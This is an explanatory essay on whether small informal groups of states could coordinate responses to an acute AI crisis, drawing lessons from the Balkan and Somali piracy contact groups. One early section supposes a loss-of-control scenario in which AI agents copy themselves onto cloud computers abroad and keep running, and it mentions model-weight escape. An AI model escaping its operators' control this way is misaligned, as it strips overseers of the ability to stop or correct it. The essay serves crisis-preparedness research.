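# Could Informal Contact Groups of States Coordinate the Response to an Acute AI Crisis?

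## What is a contact group, and what would an acute AI crisis demand of one?

A contact group is a small, informal set of states that coordinates policy on one crisis, with no charter and no power of its own to bind anyone. Governments have mostly formed them in response to wars. Canada, France, West Germany, the UK and the US set one up in 1978 to work on the independence of Namibia, six powers formed one in 1994 for the former Yugoslavia, and another began work in 2009 on piracy off Somalia. None has handled an emergency caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

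A contact group may have to coordinate the response to an acute AI crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, looked at the UN, the EU, the G20 and several other bodies and found none that seemed well suited to managing a global AI crisis. A contact group needs no treaty and can start with a few phone calls, so it is an obvious candidate. Whether it is a good one depends on how these groups work and on what governments would have to do in an AI emergency.

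### The form

States join a contact group when a founding member invites them, as Reid (1999) explained in a study of how the UN Security Council works out of public view. Members meet as needed, sometimes in the delegates' lounge at UN headquarters or in one member's offices, and don't have to keep a record. The group has no permanent staff and no charter. Without a charter it has no voting rule, so it can do only what all its members accept. Each member carries out its share with its own diplomats, money or troops. The group exists for one crisis and tends to fade when the crisis ends or its members lose interest.

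Real contact groups stray from this pattern. In 2011 a large group of more than thirty governments and organisations declared itself the Contact Group on Libya, and since 2022 a Ukraine Defense Contact Group has coordinated military supplies. Whitfield (2025) warns in *Minilateral Mechanisms for Peacemaking in a Multipolar World* that a group's label is a poor guide to what it does. Many groups also leave few documents, so she relied heavily on interviews, some seventy-five for that report and more than two hundred for her earlier work. Much of what is known about contact groups comes from people who took part in them or dealt with them.

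The closest equivalent to a contact group is a group of friends, an informal set of states that supports a mediator, often the UN Secretary-General, instead of managing the crisis itself. The first one formed in 1990 around Álvaro de Soto, the UN's mediator in El Salvador's civil war. Colombia, Mexico, Spain and Venezuela supported him with their contacts and leverage, and he compared his own role to that of "a very authoritarian conductor". The members of a contact group do the diplomacy themselves, with no mediator directing them, which works well while they agree but leaves nobody to settle their disagreements.

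A formal international organisation, such as the UN or the World Trade Organization, is based on a treaty and has its own staff and rules. *Informal Governance in World Politics*, by Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker, distinguishes these organisations from a large class of informal bodies in which states meet regularly without a formal secretariat. The G20 is one such body. It differs from a contact group mainly because it meets on a schedule and takes up whatever is on the agenda. The distinction between formal and informal is not always sharp, because an informal body such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a network of national bank regulators, can operate as formally as some treaty organisations.

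A hotline is simpler than a contact group. The line between Moscow and Washington, set up after the Cuban missile crisis, lets the two governments reach each other quickly but leaves what they do next up to them. It is a kind of notification channel, a standing line with named officials at each end for warning another government of an incident. A military coalition provides armed force. In Libya, a coalition worked alongside a contact group. NATO coordinated the air campaign, while the Contact Group met five times and dealt with political questions, such as whom to recognise as the country's legitimate authority.

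Whitfield counted only four friends groups, contact groups and similar bodies in 1990, but more than thirty by 2009. The end of the Cold War explains much of the growth. The permanent members of the Security Council had cast 238 vetoes by 1990, and once they began to cooperate there was much more peacemaking to organise. Reid also attributes the growth to changes in the informal closed meetings where the Council had long held its real discussions. These meetings acquired their own room in 1978, and eventually a chair and a printed agenda. Their number rose from 62 in 1988 to 229 in 1997. As they became more formal, the bargaining moved to smaller groups that were still informal.

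Westerwinter and colleagues argue that informal arrangements are faster and more flexible than treaties, take less effort to negotiate, and let states bypass a formal body they dislike. In 2009, the writer Moisés Naím made a related case for bringing in the smallest number of countries that can make the largest difference to a problem, an approach diplomats call minilateral. These groups are fast compared with treaties, but nobody designed them to settle anything the same day.

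### What counts as an acute AI crisis

An acute AI crisis is an emergency that AI systems cause or drive, that crosses borders, and that worsens within hours or days. This definition leaves out a lot of serious harm, including what *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls standing conditions. For instance, OpenAI reports that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. That harm is worldwide, but it has no clear start or end, so a crisis group would have no particular day on which to meet. A failure can also hurt people in two countries and still be one that either country can fix alone. The useful test, from the framework that Gomez and colleagues built, is whether containing the incident takes international coordination.

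The same framework has a short list of triggers, which are conditions that governments agree on in advance and that start a notification or a response when met. Three kinds of event trigger an international response before anyone has confirmed harm: an AI system helping someone towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; the escape or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; and a developer's loss of control over its system. The team tested the framework on ten incidents and found that five needed an international response. It rated the one loss-of-control case, which involved an autonomous agent, as only an alert, so an early incident of this kind may not look like an emergency even to people using a checklist.

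Three hypothetical scenarios show how much such crises could differ.

In scenario A, a frontier developer, one of the companies that build the most capable models, discovers that its AI agents have copied themselves onto rented cloud computers in several countries and are still running there. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools as a person would. This scenario is a case of loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot promptly stop it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use a very similar example and point out that imagining it raises the questions of who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it and what law would let anyone stop it. Delay is especially dangerous here. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in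 *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

In scenario B, an unknown attacker uses AI to find and exploit weaknesses in the power grids and water systems of several states. The closest precedent is WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017 and forced British hospitals to divert ambulances. Wilkinson and colleagues credit quick, informal cooperation among experts for much of the response. But WannaCry was an easy case because Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier and an independent researcher stopped the spread the same day by buying a domain name. The formal accusation against a North Korean-linked group came only later. In scenario B, the defenders have no such simple way to stop the attack, which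 changes as they respond, and some of the states that need to cooperate suspect each other.

In Scenario C, one AI provider goes down without warning, perhaps after a faulty update, and banks and hospitals in many states simultaneously lose a system they depend on. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report that heavy reliance on a few AI systems in finance or healthcare could turn one disruption into a much wider failure. There is no culprit to catch, so the response consists of restoring the service and deciding whose needs come first.

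The scenarios can also overlap, and for the first few hours governments might not know whether they were in scenario A or scenario B. In *Responding to the Unknown*, a crisis exercise from the Institute for Security and Technology, players began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and then had to deal with signs of foreign interference.

### Five tasks, and who can do them

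In any of these cases, somebody has to notice the incident, explain its cause, decide what to do, act on the systems and companies involved, and inform the public. A contact group consists of states, which can do only part of this by themselves.

Detecting an AI crisis is largely left to private companies. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' tests before release and their own monitoring afterwards, with little checking by outsiders. In scenario A the developer or a cloud company would probably know first. In scenario C everyone would know at once. In scenario B the developer might not notice at all. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, describes state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and came to light only through intelligence services and investigative journalists. The EU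 and California now require companies to report incidents, but mostly after harm has occurred. Under California's SB 53, the escape of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows.

Attribution, which means establishing what caused an incident and who is responsible, needs both companies and governments. Private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, as Wilkinson and colleagues stress. Governments have the intelligence services, and an accusation carries diplomatic weight only when a government makes it, as when the UK and the EU jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024. Scenario B needs a great deal of this intelligence and diplomatic work, while Scenario C needs little.

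Deciding how to respond is the job of states, and contact groups exist for this task, but few governments have prepared for it. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the new reporting laws will work only if the government receiving a report can already attribute, contain and remedy the incident.

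Action again takes both companies and governments. A developer can switch off a model, a cloud company can close an account, and a software firm can issue a patch. A government can order them to do so if it has the legal power and the company or the machines are within its reach. Mengesha and colleagues note that cutting off computing power is easier where the computers are located. A contact group cannot give orders, so in scenario A it would depend on a member state with the necessary legal power and reach, or on companies willing to act without an order.

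A pilot study by the same team gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The researchers rated thirteen capabilities a government might need against a library of crisis scenarios, and joint international action came near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. But when they counted only measures that could stop the chain of events outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32 per cent, the highest share of any measure. Coordination therefore helps in most crises but rarely ends one. The ratings are the team's own, with at most two per capability, and the researchers treat the ranking as tentative. Even so, a fuller study would be unlikely to reverse the finding about coordination.

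Informing the public falls mainly to governments, though a company's customers will expect to hear from the company. Early on there may be very little to tell. During WannaCry, the British media could report the diverted ambulances but had little information about the source, and political leaders fell back on reassuring people that the attack was global and untargeted. A group of states can try to keep its members from contradicting one another. This has some value, since disputes over blame and origin were, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, among the reasons governments cooperated so badly on COVID-19.

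### Has anyone proposed an AI contact group?

As of December 2026 there seems to be no published proposal for a contact group for AI crises, at least not by that name, though several ideas come close. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for rapid multinational protocols for suspending risky experiments, halting the deployment of a model or freezing financial flows. Its precedent is the emergency committee of the World Health Organization, which is part of a formal organisation and works under binding regulations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would give the decisions to an executive council with the US and China as its first members. The council would be the size of a contact group, but it would operate under a formal agreement.

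Wilkinson and colleagues want rapid-response teams of technical experts from allied states, based in the international network of AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. These teams would diagnose the threat and help contain it, leaving policy to others. Ebner and colleagues recommend informal diplomacy that includes companies and civil society, mainly to build trust and a shared vocabulary of risk. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) considers small, informal, like-minded groups as a place to settle norms for AI, which is slower work than managing an emergency.

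Arguments for and against an AI contact group must therefore rely on analogy. The most useful comparisons are the contact group for the Balkans, which had to keep Russia and the Western powers talking to each other, and the one for Somali piracy, which had to work with the companies that owned the ships.

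## What did the Balkan Contact Group achieve, and what held it together?

The Contact Group for the former Yugoslavia, formed in 1994, grew out of failed peace talks. War had broken out in Bosnia in 1992 between the republic's Serbs, Croats and Muslims. The UN and the EU set up a joint peace conference in Geneva, with Cyrus Vance mediating for the UN and David Owen for the EU. By early 1993 the mediators had a detailed plan to make Bosnia a loose state of largely self-governing cantons, where a large international force that included American soldiers would keep the peace.

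### Why governments took over from the mediators

Bill Clinton became US president in January 1993 and decided within weeks not to back the Vance-Owen plan. Carl Bildt, who succeeded Owen as the EU's negotiator in 1995, writes in *Bosnia to war, to Dayton, and to its slow peace*, an essay for the European Council on Foreign Relations, that the talks had virtually no chance after that decision because parties to a war watch for any sign that outsiders disagree. The mediators had also done little to win Washington over. A reviewer of Owen's memoir in The New York Review of Books noted with disbelief that he had met every major European head of state but had no contact with the American president until 1994.

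The conference also had a weakness that better diplomacy would not have fixed. As Andreatta points out in *The Bosnian War and the New World Order* (1997), Vance and Owen represented organisations and had a mandate only for diplomacy, with no say over the use of force. The governments that controlled soldiers could leave the problem to the mediators, and most had no strong reason to take the lead. He adds that the governments that criticised the mediators most contributed least to the military operations.

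Then, early in 1994, Russia and the United States each got results on their own. Russia persuaded the Bosnian Serbs to pull their heavy weapons back from the mountains around Sarajevo, and American diplomats, with German support, got the Bosnian Croats and Muslims to stop fighting each other and form a federation. The warring parties began to think they could get more from the Americans than from the Geneva conference.

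The United States wanted a common approach with Europe, but it did not want to negotiate with twelve EU governments. Nor would it work through the Troika, the small team of governments that then represented the EU abroad. Greece held the EU presidency, and its policy on Yugoslavia conflicted with the American one. According to the fullest study of the group, Schwegmann's *The Contact Group and Its Impact on the European Institutional Structure* (2000), the Europeans who mattered to the Americans were Britain and France, which had permanent seats on the Security Council, and Germany. To get around this, Owen suggested sending three experts to talk to the Americans and Russians, one each for the EU, the UN and the Geneva conference. The three were British, French and German, and the European governments left out soon complained.

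The group's foreign ministers first met in London in late April 1994. A British source quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia and West Join Efforts To Find Peace Deal for Bosnia* said the warring parties had "exploited differences of approach" between outside countries, and the group was meant to close those gaps. In *Another walk-on part for Moscow*, the commentator Eyal criticized governments for trying this only after the EU, the UN and NATO had each dealt with the problem, when they could have done it at the start.

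### How the group worked

Members met at three levels: foreign ministers, political directors (the senior diplomats just below them) and working-level experts. Meetings usually came after some event, with little preparation. The host chaired each meeting, so there was no permanent chair. The Office of the High Representative, which oversees the civilian side of the Bosnian peace, lists meetings between 1995 and 1999 in London, Bonn, Rome, Moscow and Washington, among other cities. The European Commission and the Troika could attend as observers.

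Like other contact groups, the Balkan Contact Group decided by consensus. According to Schwegmann, this rested on an unwritten rule that no member should push for anything that might break up the group. Members published little apart from joint statements. British and German diplomats briefly considered turning the group into a European security council, but the US and Russia opposed this because they liked the group's informality.

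### The plan of 1994

The group made its first territorial proposal in May 1994: the federation of Muslims and Croats would control 51 per cent of Bosnia and the Serbs 49 per cent, within one state. In July it followed with a final map and a short list of constitutional principles. The Serbs could keep some of the land from which they had driven other people, and each half of the country could have close ties with Serbia or Croatia. Earlier mediators had worked out their plans with the warring parties, but the Contact Group presented this one as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with rewards for accepting and threats for refusing.

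Members then pressed whichever party they had influence over. Russia pressed the Serbs, both in Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and in Pale, the Bosnian Serbs' headquarters. The US dealt with the Bosnian Muslims and Germany with the Croats, while Britain and France shuttled between the parties. The group made considerable progress. The Bosnian government reluctantly accepted the plan. Slobodan Milosevic, the president of Serbia, also supported it, and when the Bosnian Serbs refused it he closed his border with them. But the Bosnian Serbs held about 72 per cent of the country, the plan would have required them to give up nearly a third of that, and they were not losing on the battlefield.

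The members now had to carry out their threats, but they held four incompatible positions on force. The US wanted to lift the UN arms embargo for the Muslims and Croats and bomb the Bosnian Serbs. Britain and France had peacekeepers who would be easy targets for revenge, and they threatened to withdraw them if the Americans acted alone. Russia opposed air strikes and considered pulling out its own peacekeepers if the Americans attacked. Germany wanted to lift the embargo and keep the peacekeepers in place, which was hard to combine. Because the group decided by consensus, sanctions were the only option left.

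The ministers' statement after their Geneva meeting at the end of July was accordingly mild (United Nations, 1994). They would ask the Security Council to extend the sanctions on Serbia and enforce the existing ones better. Those sanctions were already more than two years old and had not slowed the Serbs, as reported at the time in the Los Angeles Times' *Christopher, Contact Group Face Hard Choices in Bosnian Conflict* (1994). Even this much had been difficult, because the British and French had agreed "very reluctantly" to the idea of penalties, according to a declassified document from July (CIA, 1994).

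The group then held together for a year while the war went on. Early in 1995, The Independent wrote that the five envoys could congratulate themselves on surviving as a united group, but that "Bosnia is another story". According to an article from the journal *Survival*, excerpted in Prospect's *Survival the IISS quarterly*, the stalemate between America and Europe "paralysed the Contact Group". In his ECFR essay, Bildt calls the 1994 proposal "a peace plan in name only", because the members could not agree on a political structure to go with the map, and he thinks its failure prolonged the war. His claim about prolonging the war is hard to check, since no other plan had all five governments behind it in 1994. His explanation is easier to accept, since a proposal that all five governments can sign may be one that none of them will fight for.

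### Who produced the Dayton settlement?

The war turned in the summer of 1995. In July Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica and Zepa, two enclaves that the UN had promised to protect, and massacred Muslims from Srebrenica. In August the Croatian army retook the Krajina, a Serb-held region of Croatia, and Croat and Muslim forces then pushed the Serbs back in western Bosnia. Britain, France and the Netherlands sent 10,000 well-armed troops to Sarajevo who could protect the peacekeepers.

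American policy also changed, partly because of an earlier promise. *Principals' Review of Bosnia Policy* (Lake 1994), a December 1994 memo to Clinton from his national security adviser, Anthony Lake, refers to Clinton's decision in principle to send ground troops to help the UN peacekeepers withdraw. By mid-1995 a British and French withdrawal was a real possibility, and American soldiers would have to go in to get them out. Clinton was also under attack in Congress over Bosnia. Lake drew up a seven-point peace plan. Peter Galbraith, then US ambassador to Croatia, told ADST, an American oral history archive, that Richard Holbrooke, the assistant secretary of state for Europe, had the job of presenting it to the Contact Group and the Balkan leaders. So the group received this plan from Washington instead of writing it.

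The terms were still largely the group's own. NATO began bombing the Bosnian Serbs at the end of August, and by the second week of September they were in retreat. Holbrooke recalled in the State Department's *Richard Holbrooke, Roberts Owen Interview* (1996) that the Americans could either drop the Contact Group map and encourage the Croats and Muslims to win the war outright, or use the moment to get the map accepted at last. They stuck with the map, which he called probably the most important strategic decision of the whole effort. One reason was that Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, had negotiated the 1994 plan himself and did not want to reopen it. Holbrooke's team let the Croat and Muslim offensive continue until it was about 20 kilometres from Banja Luka, a major Serb-held city. The Serb share of the land fell from roughly 70 per cent to near the 50 per cent that the map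 required.

On 8 September the foreign ministers of Bosnia, Croatia and Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro) met in Geneva under the Contact Group's auspices and accepted a set of principles, including the 51:49 territorial split. Roberts Owen, Holbrooke's legal adviser, had started drafting the principles in longhand on a plane. He recalled that Milosevic fought hard to keep the clause on special ties between the Bosnian Serbs and Serbia, arguing that outsiders had already granted it in the 1994 texts and could not take it back. Everyone had come to treat the failed plan as the baseline, including Milosevic, whose signature the Americans most needed.

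The participants disagree about what made the Serbs negotiate. Holbrooke credited the NATO bombing and the accompanying American diplomacy. Bildt quotes a later study by CIA analysts who put the practical military effect of the air strikes at "approximately zero" and concluded that the Bosnian Serbs had already decided to accept the peace process. Bildt thinks the strikes mattered more for Alija Izetbegovic, the Bosnian president, who had begged for them and could then hardly refuse to accept a Serb entity inside Bosnia. In *Back to Dayton* (1998), a review of Holbrooke's memoir, Pauline Neville-Jones, the chief British negotiator, writes that the bombing was very important, but that it worked because the Serbs were already losing ground and Washington had offered to recognize their entity under its own name. Her account is the most convincing because it covers both the timing and the concessions.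 None of the three gives the Contact Group a leading role.

The peace talks began on 1 November at an air base near Dayton, Ohio, and lasted three weeks. Participants disagree about how the Contact Group worked there. Wolfgang Ischinger, who led the German delegation, praised it thirty years later in ADST's *Ambassador Wolfgang Ischinger* (2025). He said the heads of delegation met every morning, and everyone, including Russia, told the warring parties only what the group had agreed. He recommends the model for other conflicts, including Ukraine. Neville-Jones, who attended the same meetings, thought the Europeans were "informed but not consulted" and were expected to help where needed and approve the outcome.

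The details mostly support her. The American delegation raised the division of territory and other key issues with the parties on its own. Weeks earlier, in Moscow, the Europeans had agreed to ask for the talks to start later, to give experts time for the constitutional work. Crawford, a British diplomat who was present, recalls that Holbrooke ended the discussion by replying amiably that the dates were already in the president's diary and the talks would begin whether the Europeans came or not. But the two accounts are compatible. A group can keep its members to one message even when one member writes most of it, and Ischinger himself says that Europe would have got nowhere without American leadership and force.

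Schwegmann calls the group decisive in uniting the outside powers, but concedes that it is hard to tell whether this unity did more to produce the Dayton agreement than events on the battlefield and American pressure. He argues that large powers commit themselves more fully when they control an operation, and that the US took responsibility only after the group replaced the Geneva conference. But the US did so more than a year later, and the prospect of having to evacuate the peacekeepers explains the timing better. He also argues that no European state objected to the group as such, only to being left out, so most must have preferred it to the alternatives. This is weak evidence, because a government with soldiers in Bosnia will want a seat wherever others are discussing air strikes, whatever it thinks of the arrangement.

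The participants' accounts support the narrower claim that the group wrote the terms everyone later went back to and kept Russia involved. In October 1995 Russia still rejected an all-NATO command for the peacekeeping force, and Holbrooke would not compromise on it. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia and the West Still at Odds Over Bosnia* reported that, at the same time, Bildt was crediting Moscow with the key role in securing a ceasefire, by supplying gas to Sarajevo. The American and Russian defence ministers settled the command question between themselves, and Russian troops joined the NATO-led force. Ischinger remembered the Russian delegation as cooperative throughout.

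### Albania and Kosovo

In February 1997 the Albanian president, Sali Berisha, asked for international intervention in his country, which had fallen into crisis. The Contact Group did nothing, though it was by then nearly three years old and Italy had joined the year before. The Office of the High Representative's list of the group's meetings, which is incomplete, shows none between October 1996 and May 1997.

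Schwegmann explains why. Italy and Greece, the countries most exposed to the crisis and its refugees, thought it could destabilise the region, while Germany and the US considered that unlikely. Italy wanted Berisha to stay on, whereas Germany and the US wanted him to resign. Nobody in the West saw a reason to involve Russia. Italy and France eventually joined a separate military coalition, Operation Alba, without Britain or Germany. The members were used to meeting, but they disagreed about what was happening and how urgent it was, and a contact group cannot make its members meet.

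Kosovo, a Serbian province with an Albanian majority, was a harder case because the members did agree that it mattered. Germany had foreseen the problem, and in 1995 Chancellor Helmut Kohl instructed Ischinger to get Kosovo onto the agenda of the Bosnian talks. The Americans, British, French and Russians all refused, saying Bosnia was difficult enough. The group first called for dialogue over Kosovo in September 1997. Neither its appeals nor the sanctions that followed had much effect on Milosevic.

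By the summer of 1998 the Western members wanted to threaten Milosevic with NATO air strikes, but Russia would not allow the Security Council to authorise them. Russia had its own separatist war in Chechnya and feared the precedent that a NATO attack on a sovereign state would set. An attack would also sideline the Council, where Russia had a veto. The group worked around the disagreement for a while by having Holbrooke negotiate with Milosevic on behalf of all the members while NATO, without Russia, issued the ultimatum. The resulting October agreement put some 2,000 unarmed or lightly armed monitors into Kosovo, but it had failed by the winter.

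The arrangement broke down at Rambouillet, a château near Paris where the group summoned both sides in February 1999. The group had three negotiators there: Christopher Hill for the US, Boris Mayorski for Russia and Wolfgang Petritsch for the EU. They worked well together on autonomy for Kosovo. But Moscow had ordered Mayorski not to negotiate on the security annex, the part of the agreement that would bring in NATO troops, and the group as a whole never discussed it. When the Yugoslav delegation received the annex, Mayorski was not representing the group, and the delegation could later declare that it had never seen a Contact Group draft on NATO's role. In mid-February, Hill also decided with the British and French foreign ministers, without telling Mayorski, to fly to Belgrade for a last attempt at a deal. Mayorski considered walking out over this.

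The Kosovo Albanians signed in March, and Mayorski refused to attend. Within a week NATO was bombing Yugoslavia. The group held one unofficial meeting during the air campaign, in April, and issued no statement. Its work moved to the G8, where Russia could rejoin the talks without appearing to accept the bombing.

The Rambouillet talks would probably have failed under any sponsor, because Milosevic did not believe NATO would act and the Kosovo Albanian delegation included guerrilla leaders who preferred NATO's help to a compromise. Russia stayed with the group over Bosnia but not over Kosovo because the military questions were different. At Dayton, the question was who would command a force that all the parties had invited, and Russia could accept an answer to that. At Rambouillet, the group had to decide whether to bomb a state that refused to sign.

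### Influence over the parties

The group was useful in Bosnia because its members could together put pressure on every side in the war. They could give or withhold arms, aid, recognition and trade, which no mediator could do. The group had no staff, but its members had seats in organisations with thousands of staff that could carry out its decisions. The US led NATO, the three European members could draw on the EU's money, and the permanent members of the Security Council drafted the resolutions that gave the arrangements legal cover. Chandler, a critic of the whole system, also writes in *The Bosnian Protectorate and the Implications for Kosovo* that the group decided on a policy and then called on international institutions to carry it out.

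The success at Dayton can obscure the limits of this influence. The members had to work through intermediaries, and in 1994 they won over Milosevic but the Bosnian Serbs still refused. Zucconi, in *The former Yugoslavia*, found that Russia helped in the spring of 1994 by putting pressure on Serbia and later wanted rewards for Serbia in return. By 1998 the influence had weakened, and Milosevic was ignoring Russian mediation along with everyone else's.

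Members would need different sources of influence in an AI crisis. In scenario A, where AI agents have escaped, there is no warring party and no patron to put pressure on one. A member's influence would be its legal power over the developer or a cloud company. The comparison with Milosevic is discouraging, because a developer could agree to everything the group asked and still be unable to stop its agents. Scenario C, the sudden failure of a widely used AI provider, looks easier. The provider wants the service back as much as anyone does, so its home government would need to do little persuading.

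The members of an AI contact group would also find it harder to hand their decisions to another body to carry out. The Balkan group could turn to NATO for troops, but no comparable organisation exists for AI.

Scenario B, the AI-driven attack on power grids and water systems, is closest to the Balkan case because it involves an attacker that some state may have influence over. The other states would want that state in the group most, as they wanted Russia in 1994. If it turned out to be protecting the attacker, the rest would have to choose between keeping it in the group and discussing how to respond to the attack.

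## How did the Somali piracy group coordinate navies, shippers and courts?

No government backed the Somali pirates, so the piracy contact group avoided the kind of quarrel that split the Balkan one. From 2008 pirates in small, fast boats seized merchant ships off Somalia and held the crews for ransom, and almost every state wanted this to stop. The problems were practical. Rival navies were sending warships to the same waters, the ships under attack belonged to private companies, and the Western navies that caught pirates did not want to take them home for trial.

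In December 2008, UN Security Council Resolution 1851 encouraged states to set up a mechanism for cooperating against piracy. The United States called the first meeting of the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia (CGPCS) at the UN in New York on 14 January 2009, and 24 states and five organisations took part. The group was not a UN body. The UN neither funded nor staffed it, according to Proceedings (2012), a US Coast Guard magazine. Donna Hopkins, an American diplomat who helped start the group and later chaired it, said its founders "deliberately established" it outside the UN system to keep it inclusive, apolitical and quick to change. She is quoted in *Towards a Maritime Security Architecture for the Western Indian Ocean* (Bueger, Larsen and Schätzlein, 2019), a review written for the group's members.

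### An open group

The group had no formal membership. Any government or organisation that wanted to join wrote to Hopkins at the State Department. Henk Swarttouw, the Dutch diplomat who then chaired it, told Hoge (2011) that about sixty countries and more than twenty organisations were taking part by November 2011. The group had the informality and single purpose of a contact group, but it was much larger than contact groups usually are.

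The whole group met in a plenary, at first three times a year, with a different volunteer country chairing each time. Egypt, Japan, Norway and Singapore each took a turn. Most of the work happened in smaller working groups, which any participant could attend and which reported to the plenary for approval. Britain chaired the one on naval coordination, Denmark the one on law and the US the one on the shipping industry. A fourth dealt with public information, and in 2011 the plenary added a fifth to pursue the people on land who financed the pirates. The US acted as an informal secretariat, keeping the contact list and the archive.

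Christian Bueger, a political scientist in Copenhagen who helped to coordinate a project on the group's lessons, sees the group as part of a wider trend. His *New Comment forthcoming with MUNPLanet* describes a rise in informal mechanisms that commentators call "experimental governance", in which participants try an arrangement, see how it works and change it, instead of settling the rules first. The piracy group fits this description well in its early years. It created subgroups when a problem came up and closed some of them when the work was done, and its members needed nobody's permission to do either.

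### Ships and navies

The working group on shipping first met in London in February 2009, at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. CGPCS's *Report of Working Group 3* (2009) lists an American chairman, China and Russia as participants, and Iran and Syria as observers. Panama and Liberia, where much of the world's merchant fleet is registered, also attended, along with eleven organizations representing shipowners, insurers, seafarers and others.

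Shipping and insurance bodies brought the working group a finished text, *Best Management Practices*, which they had drafted in consultation with the navies in the area. It advised companies on planning the voyage, training the crew and keeping watch, especially at dawn and dusk. *Best Management Practices* noted that pirates had not yet taken any ship travelling at 15 knots or more. Most ships in the region were already following the advice, so the working group's main contribution was to endorse the text and work out how to reach the rest.

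The text also set out how a ship and the navies should keep in touch:

- The company registered the ship and its route with the Maritime Security Centre – Horn of Africa, which the EU's naval force ran.
- Three or four days before entering the dangerous area, the captain began reporting the ship's position to a British office in Dubai, UKMTO. That office talked to the ships and passed what it learned to the naval commanders.
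- In an attack, the captain called an emergency number from a list prepared in advance.

Some delegations wanted captains to have a single point of contact, but the working group decided the existing system worked and left it unchanged.

The EU centre also ran Mercury, an online platform for exchanging messages in real time. Officers met every quarter in Bahrain at Shared Awareness and Deconfliction (SHADE) meetings, which the EU force chaired jointly with the American-led Combined Maritime Forces. China, India and Russia sent warships under their own command. Swarttouw said that these "independent deployers" worked with the coalitions "marvelously", though as the group's chairman he had every reason to say so. Still, China's navy later contributed a report on its escort work to the group's lessons project, and India and Pakistan both took part. It probably helped that SHADE asks participants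 to avoid politically sensitive remarks and criticism of any particular nation, according to the forum's web page, MSCIO's *SHADE*.

SHADE was separate from the contact group, but the British-chaired working group linked the two. The contact group looked for the ships, aircraft and money that SHADE's officers needed. Countries without navies could also contribute. Luxembourg paid a company to fly patrol aircraft, and the contact group thanked it at the group's seventh plenary.

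The reporting system still operates, but it can work as designed without preventing further hijackings. On 20 April 2026 the maritime police of Puntland, a region of northern Somalia, told the EU force that pirates had hijacked a fishing boat. By the next day pirates had also taken a tanker, the Honour 25, whose last known position was 28 nautical miles from the boat, according to EUNAVFOR's *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia*. The force sent warnings to other ships in the area.

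### Courts

The legal working group found a way to try the pirates the navies caught. Lessons from Piracy's *Prosecuting Pirates* (2013), a summary of an article by the lawyer Douglas Guilfoyle, who took part, presents the group as a mechanism for coordinating prosecutions in a response that nobody ran centrally. Lessons from Piracy is a Cardiff University archive where people involved in the campaign recorded their experience. A navy would hand suspects to a state in the region, such as Kenya or the Seychelles, which would try and imprison them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime helped improve the courts and prisons, and a trust fund, run under UN auspices since 2010, helped with the costs.

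The campaign group Oceans Beyond Piracy counted about 1,200 people who had faced or were facing prosecution, as reported in Lessons from Piracy's *Reflections*. Somalia had 402 of them, Kenya 164, Yemen 129 and the Seychelles 124. Almost all were the men in the boats. By then, courts had convicted two negotiators, and Belgium had arrested one pirate leader. Swarttouw had called the financiers and organisers "our next targets" in 2011, but most of them were not prosecuted.

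### Why did the attacks stop?

Pirates attacked around 200 ships a year from 2009 to 2011, then no more than a handful a year from 2013 to 2025. *Incidents of piracy off Somalia surged in 2026* (Blackburn, 2026) reports these IMO figures from an analysis by the news agency AFP. Counts of hijackings are patchier. The EU force recorded 24 in 2011 up to mid-November, out of 134 incidents, slightly down on the year before. After May 2012 the pirates did not take another large commercial ship until 2017.

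The success rate of pirate attacks fell before the number of attacks did. Swarttouw said that over two years the rate had dropped from one in two to one in thirteen, while the number of attacks was still rising. (The EU's figures for 2011 give a rate closer to one in six, so he may have meant the latest months.) Many pirates were still setting out, but more of them were failing when they reached a ship, which suggests that something had changed at sea before much had changed on land.

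**Shipping practice** is one candidate. MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026) reports that Danish shipowners still say vessels following the recommended practices are far less vulnerable. But companies careful enough to follow the advice may also run faster ships and pay for guards, so the practices may not account for all of the difference.

Armed guards are harder to dismiss as a cause of the pirates' falling success rate. The 2009 text recommended against them, but by October 2011 the British government was allowing them on ships off the Horn of Africa, and Swarttouw called them a significant factor. According to ISS Africa's *Somali piracy returns*, neither the Honour 25 nor the Sward, the merchant ship hijacked in the same month, carried armed guards. But both were also sailing unusually close to the Somali shore.

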